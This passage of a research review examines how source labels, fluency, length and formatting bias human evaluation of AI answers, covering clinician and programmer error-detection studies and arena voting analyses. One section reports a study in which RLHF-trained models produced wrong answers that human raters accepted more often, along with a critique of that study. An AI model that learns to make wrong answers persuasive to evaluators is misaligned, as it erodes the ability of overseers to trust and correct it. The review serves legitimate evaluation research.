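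Labels also affect judgements of taste. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of these, and 556 people chose which version of each better matched the intended style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with truthful labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

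The gap of 13.7 percentage points between truthful and swapped labels corresponds to a Cohen's h of 0.28, where 0.2 is a small difference between two percentages and 0.5 is a medium one. But the human label named Queneau, so some participants may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on AI judges. With the original labels, those judges had a much larger bias than the human participants, at 34.3 points. However, the three AI models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated arguments much the same under every label. Replacing human raters with AI ones therefore does not reliably remove the effect.

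Some of these results may reflect extra trust in humans rather than distrust of AI. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, unlabelled comments scored about the same as those labelled AI, so the difference came from extra trust in humans. Kapadia and colleagues found that people rated AI-style financial advice 0.47 standard deviations higher in overall quality when it carried an expert's label than when it carried none. In the Queneau experiment, truthful labels lowered the share choosing GPT-4 by about as much as swapped labels raised it. A study that compares only human and AI labels cannot show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them.

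### How raters guess the source

Leaving off the label prevents these effects only if raters cannot work out the source themselves. Deleting giveaway phrases, as in the Reddit and Hannover comparisons, leaves most of an answer's style intact. In a series of paired answers, a rater may soon notice that one answer in each pair is long, orderly and free of typing errors, and can then use that style to guess which answers came from AI.

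How often raters recognise AI text varies widely. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that most people did little better than guessing, particularly with text. Experts often did no better. Medical school admissions readers could tell whether a person or AI had written a personal statement 56% of the time, and experienced oral surgeons could tell with research manuscripts 54% of the time. But two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

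Ramos counted only two of 24 results for text as clearly better than chance, but this understates how well some raters do. He calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, not the number of texts they judged, so a result from two raters could not count as clearly better than chance even if both were right every time.

Suspicion also helps people recognize AI. In one small study in the review, people correctly identified whether they had been chatting with an AI 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them it was possible, and 52% of the time otherwise. Professionals who volunteer to evaluate AI answers have in effect had that warning.

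The length of the answers probably also affects how well raters can identify the source. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' first experiment identified it correctly about 50% of the time when the answers were short and similar in length. In the Hannover study, ChatGPT's answers were much longer than the physicians', and the raters recognised them almost every time. Nobody has tested the same raters on the same answers before and after equalising length, so this comparison is only suggestive.

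A simple calculation shows why recognition matters. Suppose that a rater takes k points off any answer that seems to come from AI, recognises a share r of the AI answers and mistakes a share f of the human answers for AI. Then:

average penalty for AI relative to human answers = k × (r − f)

A rater who is only guessing has equal r and f, so the penalty falls equally on AI and human answers and cancels out. In one study that Ramos reviewed, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts (r) and mistook 36% of human texts for AI (f). If k is 0.41, the gap between the psychiatrists' ratings of summaries under the two labels, these rates would give a net penalty of 0.09 points. The net penalty for the Hannover raters would be about 0.4, nearly the same as if every answer had been labelled.

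Individual ratings can differ widely even when raters guess the source incorrectly. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists compare GPT-4's replies to newspaper readers' problems with experts' published replies. The researchers had removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing, and the clinicians guessed the source correctly only 45% of the time, no better than chance.

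The clinicians rated the scientific quality of replies they believed were by experts at 3.75 out of 5, and of replies they believed were by AI at 2.93. When the replies were grouped by actual author, the AI replies scored slightly higher than the expert replies, 3.46 against 3.21, but the difference was not significant. The clinicians preferred the reply they attributed to an expert about 94% of the time.

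The clinicians may have marked replies down because they suspected AI, or they may have suspected AI because the replies seemed poor. The questionnaire collected guesses alongside scores, which could also have made them think of AI while rating. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored unlabelled replies to requests for advice and only at the end went back to mark the ones they thought AI had written. This order is better because it keeps the question from influencing the scores, although a low score may still influence the guess.

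### Blind and labelled panels

Neither hiding nor revealing the source of an answer is enough to make an expert panel's ratings neutral. On a blind panel, an AI answer keeps any advantage it gets from its style, but some raters may guess from that style that AI wrote it. If those raters give AI answers lower scores, the panel's average combines their lowered scores with the inflated scores of others.

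The effect of telling raters the source varies. The psychiatrists marked AI down, while the physicians in one of the X-ray studies favoured it. At Soroka hospital, AI systems scored much the same whether or not the physicians knew the source, although the two stages used different dilemmas. A label can also change how carefully raters read. If experts check answers labelled as AI more closely, they may find real errors that a blind panel would miss, but they may also miss similar errors in the human answers.

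A panel can measure the effect of the label by assigning it at random, as Sun and colleagues did. If raters believe the label, comparing AI and human answers under the same label then removes most of the effect of believed source. This method requires deceiving some of the experts, and style may still inflate their ratings. Without ground truth, the panel also can't tell from the size of the label effect which ratings were more accurate.

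## Tests of raters on answers known to be wrong

In several tests, people with relevant training accepted at least half of the answers known to be wrong. But few of the tests varied style, so people may have accepted the wrong answers for reasons other than style.

### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Many US health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' messages in online portals. A clinician is supposed to read each draft and correct it before sending. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington answered 18 simulated messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained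 serious errors.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

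On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with each error. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. So for each error, roughly four to eight physicians had evidently read at least part of the draft, since they changed something in it, but still left the error in.

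The physicians missed very different errors at similar rates. Any primary care physician should know the signs of a blood clot, but vaccination guidance changes often and is hard to keep up with. If lack of knowledge had been the main problem, they should have caught the error about the clot more often than the outdated vaccination advice. The similar rates suggest that many were not reading closely enough, although a sample of 20 is too small to rule out real differences in how often each error is missed.

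The main fault of the ketoacidosis draft was an omission, which smooth prose may have made harder to notice. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and a physician who checked it sentence by sentence might have found nothing false. But Biro and colleagues did not test a clumsier version of the draft, so their results can't show whether the prose had this effect.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. These opinions are compatible with the errors, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious fault. But too much trust is more dangerous than too much suspicion, because sending the wrong draft could leave a child with ketoacidosis at home, while rereading a sound one only wastes a minute.

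Sensitivity and criterion would be hard to calculate from this design, because a physician may edit a sound draft only to make the greeting warmer.

Clinicians may also be more selective in real use than in the simulation. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reviewed 23 studies, some of which followed clinicians answering real messages. In the studies that reported usage rates, clinicians used between about 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one study, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A clinician who ignores a draft doesn't pass on its errors, so the simulation may overstate how many faulty drafts would reach patients.

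Low use does not show, however, that clinicians catch the errors in the drafts they do use, because they often had other complaints, such as an overly nice tone or too much emphasis on booking a visit. Biro and colleagues also note that people tend to become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. If so, better drafts could contain fewer errors overall, but clinicians could miss a larger share of those that remain.

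### Sensitivity and criterion among programmers

The test of Python programmers described earlier included equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, so it allows a fuller analysis. Kaufman and colleagues paired each of 26 short programming functions with one correct and one incorrect postcondition, a line of code that checks whether a function's output is what it should be. Language models wrote all the postconditions, so the mistakes in the incorrect ones are more realistic than errors a researcher invents. About two thirds of the 86 participants were professional developers.

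One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return a single 1. The incorrect check expected two 1s, so a correct function would have failed it. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this check recognised that it was wrong.

Across all the functions, the programmers accepted 73.9% of correct checks and rejected 49.0% of incorrect ones. Their false acceptance rate was therefore 51.0%, and the formulas given earlier produce:

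z(H) = z(0.739) = 0.640

z(F) = z(0.510) = 0.025

d′ = 0.640 − 0.025 = 0.615

c = −½ × (0.640 + 0.025) = −0.333

A programmer with the same sensitivity but no bias towards accepting or rejecting would accept about 62% of correct checks and 38% of incorrect ones. The bias towards acceptance raised the false acceptance rate by 13 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy only from 62% to about 61%.

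Half the checks were wrong, so leniency did not help the programmers get more verdicts right, though it did help the experts in the earlier invented example. The programmers' leniency may still have been reasonable if they expected most of the checks to be correct.

Results also differ greatly between functions, which the overall figures don't show. Kaufman and colleagues report separate results for five functions, chosen because the gap between correct and incorrect checks was especially large or small. The last two columns were calculated for each function using the same formulas.

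| Function | Correct check accepted | Incorrect check accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 92% | 90% | 0.14 | −1.35 |
| has_close_elements | 77% | 82% | −0.20 | −0.83 |
| match_parens | 18% | 18% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| any_int | 82% | 25% | 1.61 | −0.13 |
| choose_num | 61% | 40% | 0.54 | −0.01 |

About 14 programmers judged each check on average, so these figures are rough. Even so, the programmers accepted almost everything for the first function and rejected almost everything for match_parens, and they could not tell the correct check from the incorrect one in either case. A general habit of trusting AI output cannot explain both results. Convincing mistakes and lenient raters both increase false acceptance, so the formulas cannot separate the two, and the overall criterion of −0.33 probably reflects some of each.

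Ten more programmers then thought aloud while judging checks for these five functions. Checks tended to be easier to judge when the programmers could compare them clause by clause with the function's description. For any_int, one programmer noticed that the incorrect check left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got seven of those wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

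The programmers' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the check was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly. An employer who asked for a second opinion only when the first reviewer felt unsure would therefore miss many of the mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or familiarity with language models predicted accuracy.

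The programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised an incorrect check and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Careful reading may have helped them find mistakes. But in the think-aloud sessions, people often worked through an example to confirm a suspected mistake, which suggests that some of the extra time came after they first had doubts. The difference therefore does not show that making everyone spend longer would improve their judgements.

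Kaufman and colleagues set out to study the effect of explanatory comments and did not expect such a large gap between correct and incorrect checks. They suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, or that finding a fault in a logical statement may be harder than confirming a sound one. Showing some programmers the same checks but presenting them as a colleague's work would help separate these two explanations.

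### Style among raters' own reasons

An older study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023), asked people why they had overlooked mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. The researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, checked its responses sentence by sentence, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the way people judged the answers is more likely to still be relevant.

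Twelve people with programming experience, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers accepted on Stack Overflow. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants could search the web and run code, but could not look up the questions on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about them. They had 20 minutes and completed about five questions each.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its incorrect information 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. Since ChatGPT answered 62.5% of the questions incorrectly, its wrong answers seem to have done at least as well with participants as its right ones. But the 77% is based on only about 20 preferences, and not everyone judged the same questions.

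The researchers asked participants who had missed an error what might have contributed. Seven of the 12 mentioned logical explanations or comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it.

This is direct testimony that style can mislead, but it is weak evidence of cause. People who have just learned that they made a mistake will look for a plausible excuse, and they may not know the real reason. Comprehensiveness is also partly a matter of content rather than style. Style did not always favour ChatGPT either. Of the six participants who named language as a reason for their preferences, four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured writing and two preferred the casual writing of the human answers.

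A separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers gives some idea of how the two styles differed. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human writers, and far fewer fillers, such as "I mean". It used no more words expressing certainty, so it was more assertive mainly because it hedged less.

These participants overlooked many of ChatGPT's errors even though they were generally suspicious of it, so trust in machines is unlikely to explain their mistakes. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, and they rated its answers well below the human ones for correctness, at 3.21 out of 5 against 4.41.

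Kabir and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted ChatGPT's correct answers, so the 39% can't be separated into sensitivity and criterion. The human answers don't help, because the forum had already accepted them. Participants might have overlooked just as many mistakes in bad human answers.

### Acceptance before and after RLHF

Training can change how many wrong answers raters accept. In the experiment mentioned at the start, Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from language models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per question. In the other, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program the models wrote.

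The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model, a separate model that predicts people's preferences. One reward model was built from judgements of this task, and the other was a general one built from votes on a public comparison site. The table gives the false acceptance rates for questions the question-answering model got wrong both before and after training.

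| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort by the raters does not explain the increase. Those judging answers about passages used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF. Raters also earned more for correct verdicts. But the wrong answers from before and after RLHF differed in content as well as style, so the increase does not measure inflation as defined here. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters.

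In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised serious criticisms of the training itself. They examined the code and found that it cut most of the passages short. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough text to determine the right answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so training could reward answers that sounded right with little means of checking whether they were correct. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

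Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward on questions about passages. This time they supplied the full text, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they used the newer model with the shortened text, accuracy hardly improved, so the missing text was a large part of the problem.

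Wen's team replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting off text is common in widely used training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read a long source. That reasonably describes some raters, but it is a less convincing reason to treat the results as evidence about standard RLHF, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the model enough text to find them.

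The critics did not repeat the human-rater part of the experiment, so the false acceptance rates still measure how these raters judged these answers. They show that one model's mistakes can be much harder to catch than another's, even when both answered the same questions incorrectly. But they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF would raise the rate, particularly in the large models developers train today.

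### Trust in automation

People may accept a wrong answer because they trust the system that produced it, regardless of how the answer is written. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that researchers first described this automation bias in aviation, long before software could write fluent paragraphs.

The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

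| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A bare category cannot be long, eloquent or neatly formatted, yet it misled most of these radiologists. Something similar could explain why Biro's physicians missed errors, since most of the drafts they reviewed were also sound. Experience helped the radiologists somewhat, though it did not help the programmers. Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggested category was wrong.

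Style could still worsen automation bias, for instance if a fluent explanation makes a system seem more competent. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

A randomised trial in Pakistan is sometimes taken as evidence on this point. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

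After statistical adjustment, physicians in the group with errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their rate of correct main diagnoses was 18.3 points lower. Both differences are averages over all six patients. If the errors affected results only for the three patients they concerned, the differences for those patients were roughly twice as large, or about 37 points for the main diagnosis.

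NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* presents the trial as a test of a "fluency trap", but both groups read text from the same chatbot, and the researchers varied whether the text was correct, not how fluent it was. The trial shows that the text's correctness affected physicians' diagnoses, but not what part fluency may have played.

Even the term "automation bias" may be too strong here. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because correct advice helped one group, not because wrong advice harmed the other. A physician who was unsure of a diagnosis, ignored the wrong recommendation and guessed badly would also have lowered the average. Measuring the harm would have required a third group that received no recommendations.

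One advantage of the trial over most of these tests is that physicians chose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in both groups did. The effect therefore does not depend on forcing advice on people who would normally ignore it. It also persisted after 20 hours of training that included practice in evaluating AI output critically.

### Time, difficulty and missing comparisons

Lack of time may explain some of the mistakes. Wen's freelancers had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. They could search the passage for relevant sentences but not study it. Kabir's participants had about four minutes to compare two answers and test any code. Professionals who rate AI work often have more time, as the experts in *GDPval* did.

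But more time might not solve the problem. The programmers judging AI-written checks had no such tight limit, and they usually spent around two minutes on each item. They received the same $12 gift card however well they did, so they may have had little reason to keep looking. A test that varied the time available and the reward for accuracy could show whether people were unable to find the errors or did not try hard enough.

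Some errors are also harder to find than others, so ranking groups of raters by their false acceptance rates is misleading. The programmers' lower rate (51%, compared with two thirds for the physicians) does not show that programmers are better at checking AI work. Their rates ranged from 18% to 90% across just five functions, so a different choice of mistakes could easily have reversed the order.

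A high false acceptance rate also does not show that AI errors are unusually deceptive, because none of these tests asked the same raters to find comparable errors in work by people. Physicians might miss a misspelt drug name just as often in a colleague's draft, and programmers might accept a colleague's faulty check. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment with fallacious comments, people were more accepting when they thought a human had written them. Matching human and AI errors, and presenting each in both a plain and a polished style, would separate the effect of the source from the effect of the style.

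Most of the tests also had no plainly worded version of the wrong answers for comparison. Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness, and Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of advice to radiologists, but both experiments changed the content too.

The programming test comes closest to isolating readability. Kaufman and colleagues showed people some checks with no comment and others with a plain-English comment describing exactly what the check did. Such a comment makes the code easier to follow without adding a new claim. If easier reading had made people more accepting, they should have judged more of the correct checks correctly and fewer of the incorrect ones. The researchers found no significant effect on accuracy, and no sign that the effect differed between correct and incorrect checks.

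By contrast, programmers who saw comments that left out one of the check's conditions were less accurate than those who saw exact comments, and more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The incomplete comments seem to have made them think they understood the check better than they did. This is not strictly inflation, because an incomplete comment is itself slightly misleading. There were also only about 140 judgements for each kind of comment, too few to rule out a modest effect of readability.

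## What votes on public comparison sites show about style

Most of the tests with known errors had fewer than a hundred raters. Public comparison sites, or arenas, have collected hundreds of thousands of votes, but they have no answer key. A user types a question, and two anonymous AI models answer it side by side. The user picks the better answer, declares a tie or says both are bad, and then learns which models wrote them. The best-known arena began as Chatbot Arena, a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

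AI wrote both answers, so a voter's general opinion of AI can't bias the vote towards either one, as it could if a professional had written one of them. But people often ask about things they don't know, so they may be unable to tell which answer is correct.

### From votes to a ranking

Most arenas rank models with a method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single number for its strength, β, and chooses the numbers that fit the recorded votes most closely:

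probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−D)

D = β(A) − β(B)

Only the gap between the two strengths, D, matters. When D is 0, the models are equally likely to win. The odds of A winning are e^D, so a gap of 0.69 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. Arenas usually convert the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance.

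A model could earn a high β by giving better answers or by presenting them more attractively. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to separate the two. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, had wondered why a small model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. It added the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

D = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

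Each z is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight given to that feature. LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescaled the results so that a z of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation.

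The calculation can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same two models are compared on many questions, and the gap in length between their answers varies. If the wordier model wins more often when the gap is unusually wide, the calculation attributes those extra wins to length instead of strength.

LMSYS estimated a γ of 0.249 for length. Suppose models A and B are equally strong and format their answers alike, but A's answer is one standard deviation longer. Then D is 0.249 and the odds of A winning are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, which raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If A were strong enough to win 70% of the time at equal length, the same extra length would raise its chance to 75%. The extra length has the same effect as adding about 43 points to A's rating.

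The other three features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031, each corresponding to 2% to 3% higher odds. But when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later tested an extension that also counts emojis and classifies an answer's tone from very negative to very positive. The style-controlled ranking has been the site's default since May 2025.

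### Formatting in 137,113 French votes

The largest recent analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, which matters because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

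The table shows the estimated increase in the odds of winning for a one standard deviation increase in each kind of formatting. It gives results for each feature alone, for all five together, and for all five with measures of length and language added.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
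| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Bold text had the strongest link with winning in every column, but its advantage was modest. In an otherwise even contest, 19.0% higher odds means winning 54% of the time, and 11.0% higher odds means winning 53%. The percentages are not directly comparable with LMSYS's, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference between the two answers without dividing it by the total.

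The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many headers is usually long and usually has bold text and lists too. The calculation divides the credit among the features it includes, so each estimate depends on which others are included. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes with complete language measurements, but this restriction hardly changes the estimate for bold text. With formatting alone, that estimate was 20.4% on the same votes.

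In the full analysis, greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning a vote. A more varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, was associated with 16.8% higher odds, a larger increase than for any kind of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues don't treat this as proof that voters prefer rich prose, since an answer with more technical terms or more specific information would also use more different words.

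Readability had little or no link with winning once the analysis included the other features. This may not conflict with the experiments on fluency, because the readability measures were crude. They were formulas based on properties such as word and sentence length, and two of the three had been designed for English. Zilinskas and colleagues did not measure fluency directly, so voters may still have favoured smoother prose.

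Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when the user had asked one question, and 3.1% higher odds when the user had asked several. Users who have seen a model answer follow-up questions may rely less on formatting because they have better evidence of the model's quality. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who stop in their questions or patience.

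The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Style control had similarly large effects on Compar:IA's own live ranking, which covers a somewhat different set of votes. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

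These moves look like corrections to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted rankings were more accurate by comparing them with seven benchmarks that don't depend on arena votes. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Across 38 models, its ranking correlated at 0.717 with the unadjusted Compar:IA ranking, 0.703 with the one adjusted for formatting and 0.635 with the fully adjusted one.

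Adjusting the ranking for formatting made it match all seven benchmarks slightly less well, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The full adjustment made the match worse on six benchmarks and better only on a coding benchmark that covered ten models. So there is no sign that the adjustment made the ranking a better guide to capability. However, the Epoch index had no scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so the comparison couldn't test two of the largest moves in the ranking.

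### Answer length in RSI Arena

A much smaller arena gives simpler figures for length. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same unfinished model, without human help. Visitors to a conference in San Francisco and people online then asked their own questions and compared the assistants' answers. The comparison also included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's official version of the model.

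In 999 votes that chose a winner between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shorter one and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Longer answers may deserve much of their advantage in votes. The median answer from the lowest-rated assistant, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was only 61 tokens, or about 45 words, which is too short for many questions. Assistants that wrote longer answers tended to have higher ratings overall, so the longer answer often came from the better assistant.

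Style control, which accounts for differences in the assistants' strength, made the link with length much less certain. The length coefficient was 0.169, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.370. Lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) had larger coefficients. The adjustment also narrowed the range of the ten assistants' ratings from 365 points to 208, and the best of them drew level with NVIDIA Instruct, which had led by 21 points.

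Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant, let it train for three more days and held a second round. In that round, the coefficients were 0.394 for length, 0.222 for lists and about zero for bold text. The site and voting rules stayed the same, but the assistants, the questions and probably many of the voters had changed. With about a thousand votes per round, estimates for individual features are evidently too unstable to show which kind of formatting people prefer.

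### Citations, and voters with expertise

Citations are a useful test of whether voters judge more than an answer's appearance, because a researcher can check whether a source supports the claim attached to it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 public votes on AI systems that search the web and cite what they find. Answers with more citations won more often, with 23% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation in the number of citations (coefficient 0.209).

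The researchers then used an AI system to read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and judge whether each one supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation seemed to help an answer almost as much as a supporting one. Contradicting citations made no clear difference. Some of the irrelevant pages covered related topics or differed only subtly from the claim, so voters could have missed the problem even if they had opened the page.

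Better answers may also have more citations of every kind because the system searched more thoroughly, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as purely correlational. But a source that doesn't support its claim seems unlikely to make an answer better, so these results are some of the strongest arena evidence that voters favor answers that look reliable.

Researchers seem to be more discerning. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. For the initial phase, they recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers, and gave them an hour of training. The number of citations hardly mattered (coefficient 0.039). Voters tended to favour answers with citations that supported them (0.155) and to mark down those with irrelevant or contradictory citations (−0.154).

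Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them apart. This difference in categories is unlikely to explain the negative result, because neither kind of citation counted against an answer in Search Arena. The expertise of SciArena's voters is a plausible reason for the difference between the two sites' results, but it isn't the only one. SciArena also gave both models the same 30 extracts from papers, and its voters were asking about scientific literature, where sources are central to the question.

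For length and formatting, the evidence that specialists are less easily swayed is weak. The table compares the length coefficients from several arenas.

| Arena | Voters | Length coefficient | Change in odds for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, 2024 | General public | 0.249 | +28% |
| Search Arena | General public | 0.334 | +40% |
| RSI Arena, first round | Conference visitors and people online | 0.169 (not significant) | +18% |
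| RSI Arena, second round | Visitors to the site | 0.394 | +48% |
| SciArena | Researchers | 0.141 | +15% |
| MedArena | Clinicians | 0.118 (not significant) | +13% |

Researchers and clinicians have the lowest length coefficients, and Zhao and colleagues take SciArena's as a sign of reduced length bias. But the amount of text in one standard deviation varies between sites. If SciArena's models wrote answers of similar length, one standard deviation there would be a small difference, so the coefficient could be small even if researchers liked long answers as much as other voters do. The coefficient also varies with the type of question. In Search Arena, it fell to 0.156 for simple factual questions, although the voters were still the general public.

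SciArena also can't show whether formatting sways researchers' votes, because its voters saw hardly any. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and had another model tidy up the answers.

MedArena, which is open only to clinicians, kept the formatting in the answers. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,571 preferences among 12 models, and 357 clinicians took part. Each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 88% higher odds of an answer being preferred (coefficient 0.631), while the same increase in lists was associated with 33% lower odds (−0.399).

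These estimates are large but imprecise. The confidence interval for bold text runs from 0.297 to 1.008. Bold text and lists often appear together, so the calculation may also overstate the benefit of one and the harm of the other. The estimates are too uncertain to show that clinicians like bold text and dislike lists, but they give no sign that clinicians ignore formatting.

Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that length does not meaningfully affect clinicians' view of quality once the analysis includes other factors. The confidence interval for length runs from −0.073 to 0.322, so the true figure could be zero or could exceed LMArena's 0.249. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others.

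The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to vote, although two answers of those lengths come to about 1,300 words and take roughly five minutes to read. Most of the clinicians must have skimmed, and bold text is especially useful for skimming. They still spotted some serious faults. One noticed a reference that did not exist, and another corrected a model's description of a brain cell under the microscope.

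Only 153 of the votes came with a reason. About a third of those reasons mentioned depth and detail, which could refer to content or length, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have preferred some answers that were persuasive but wrong.

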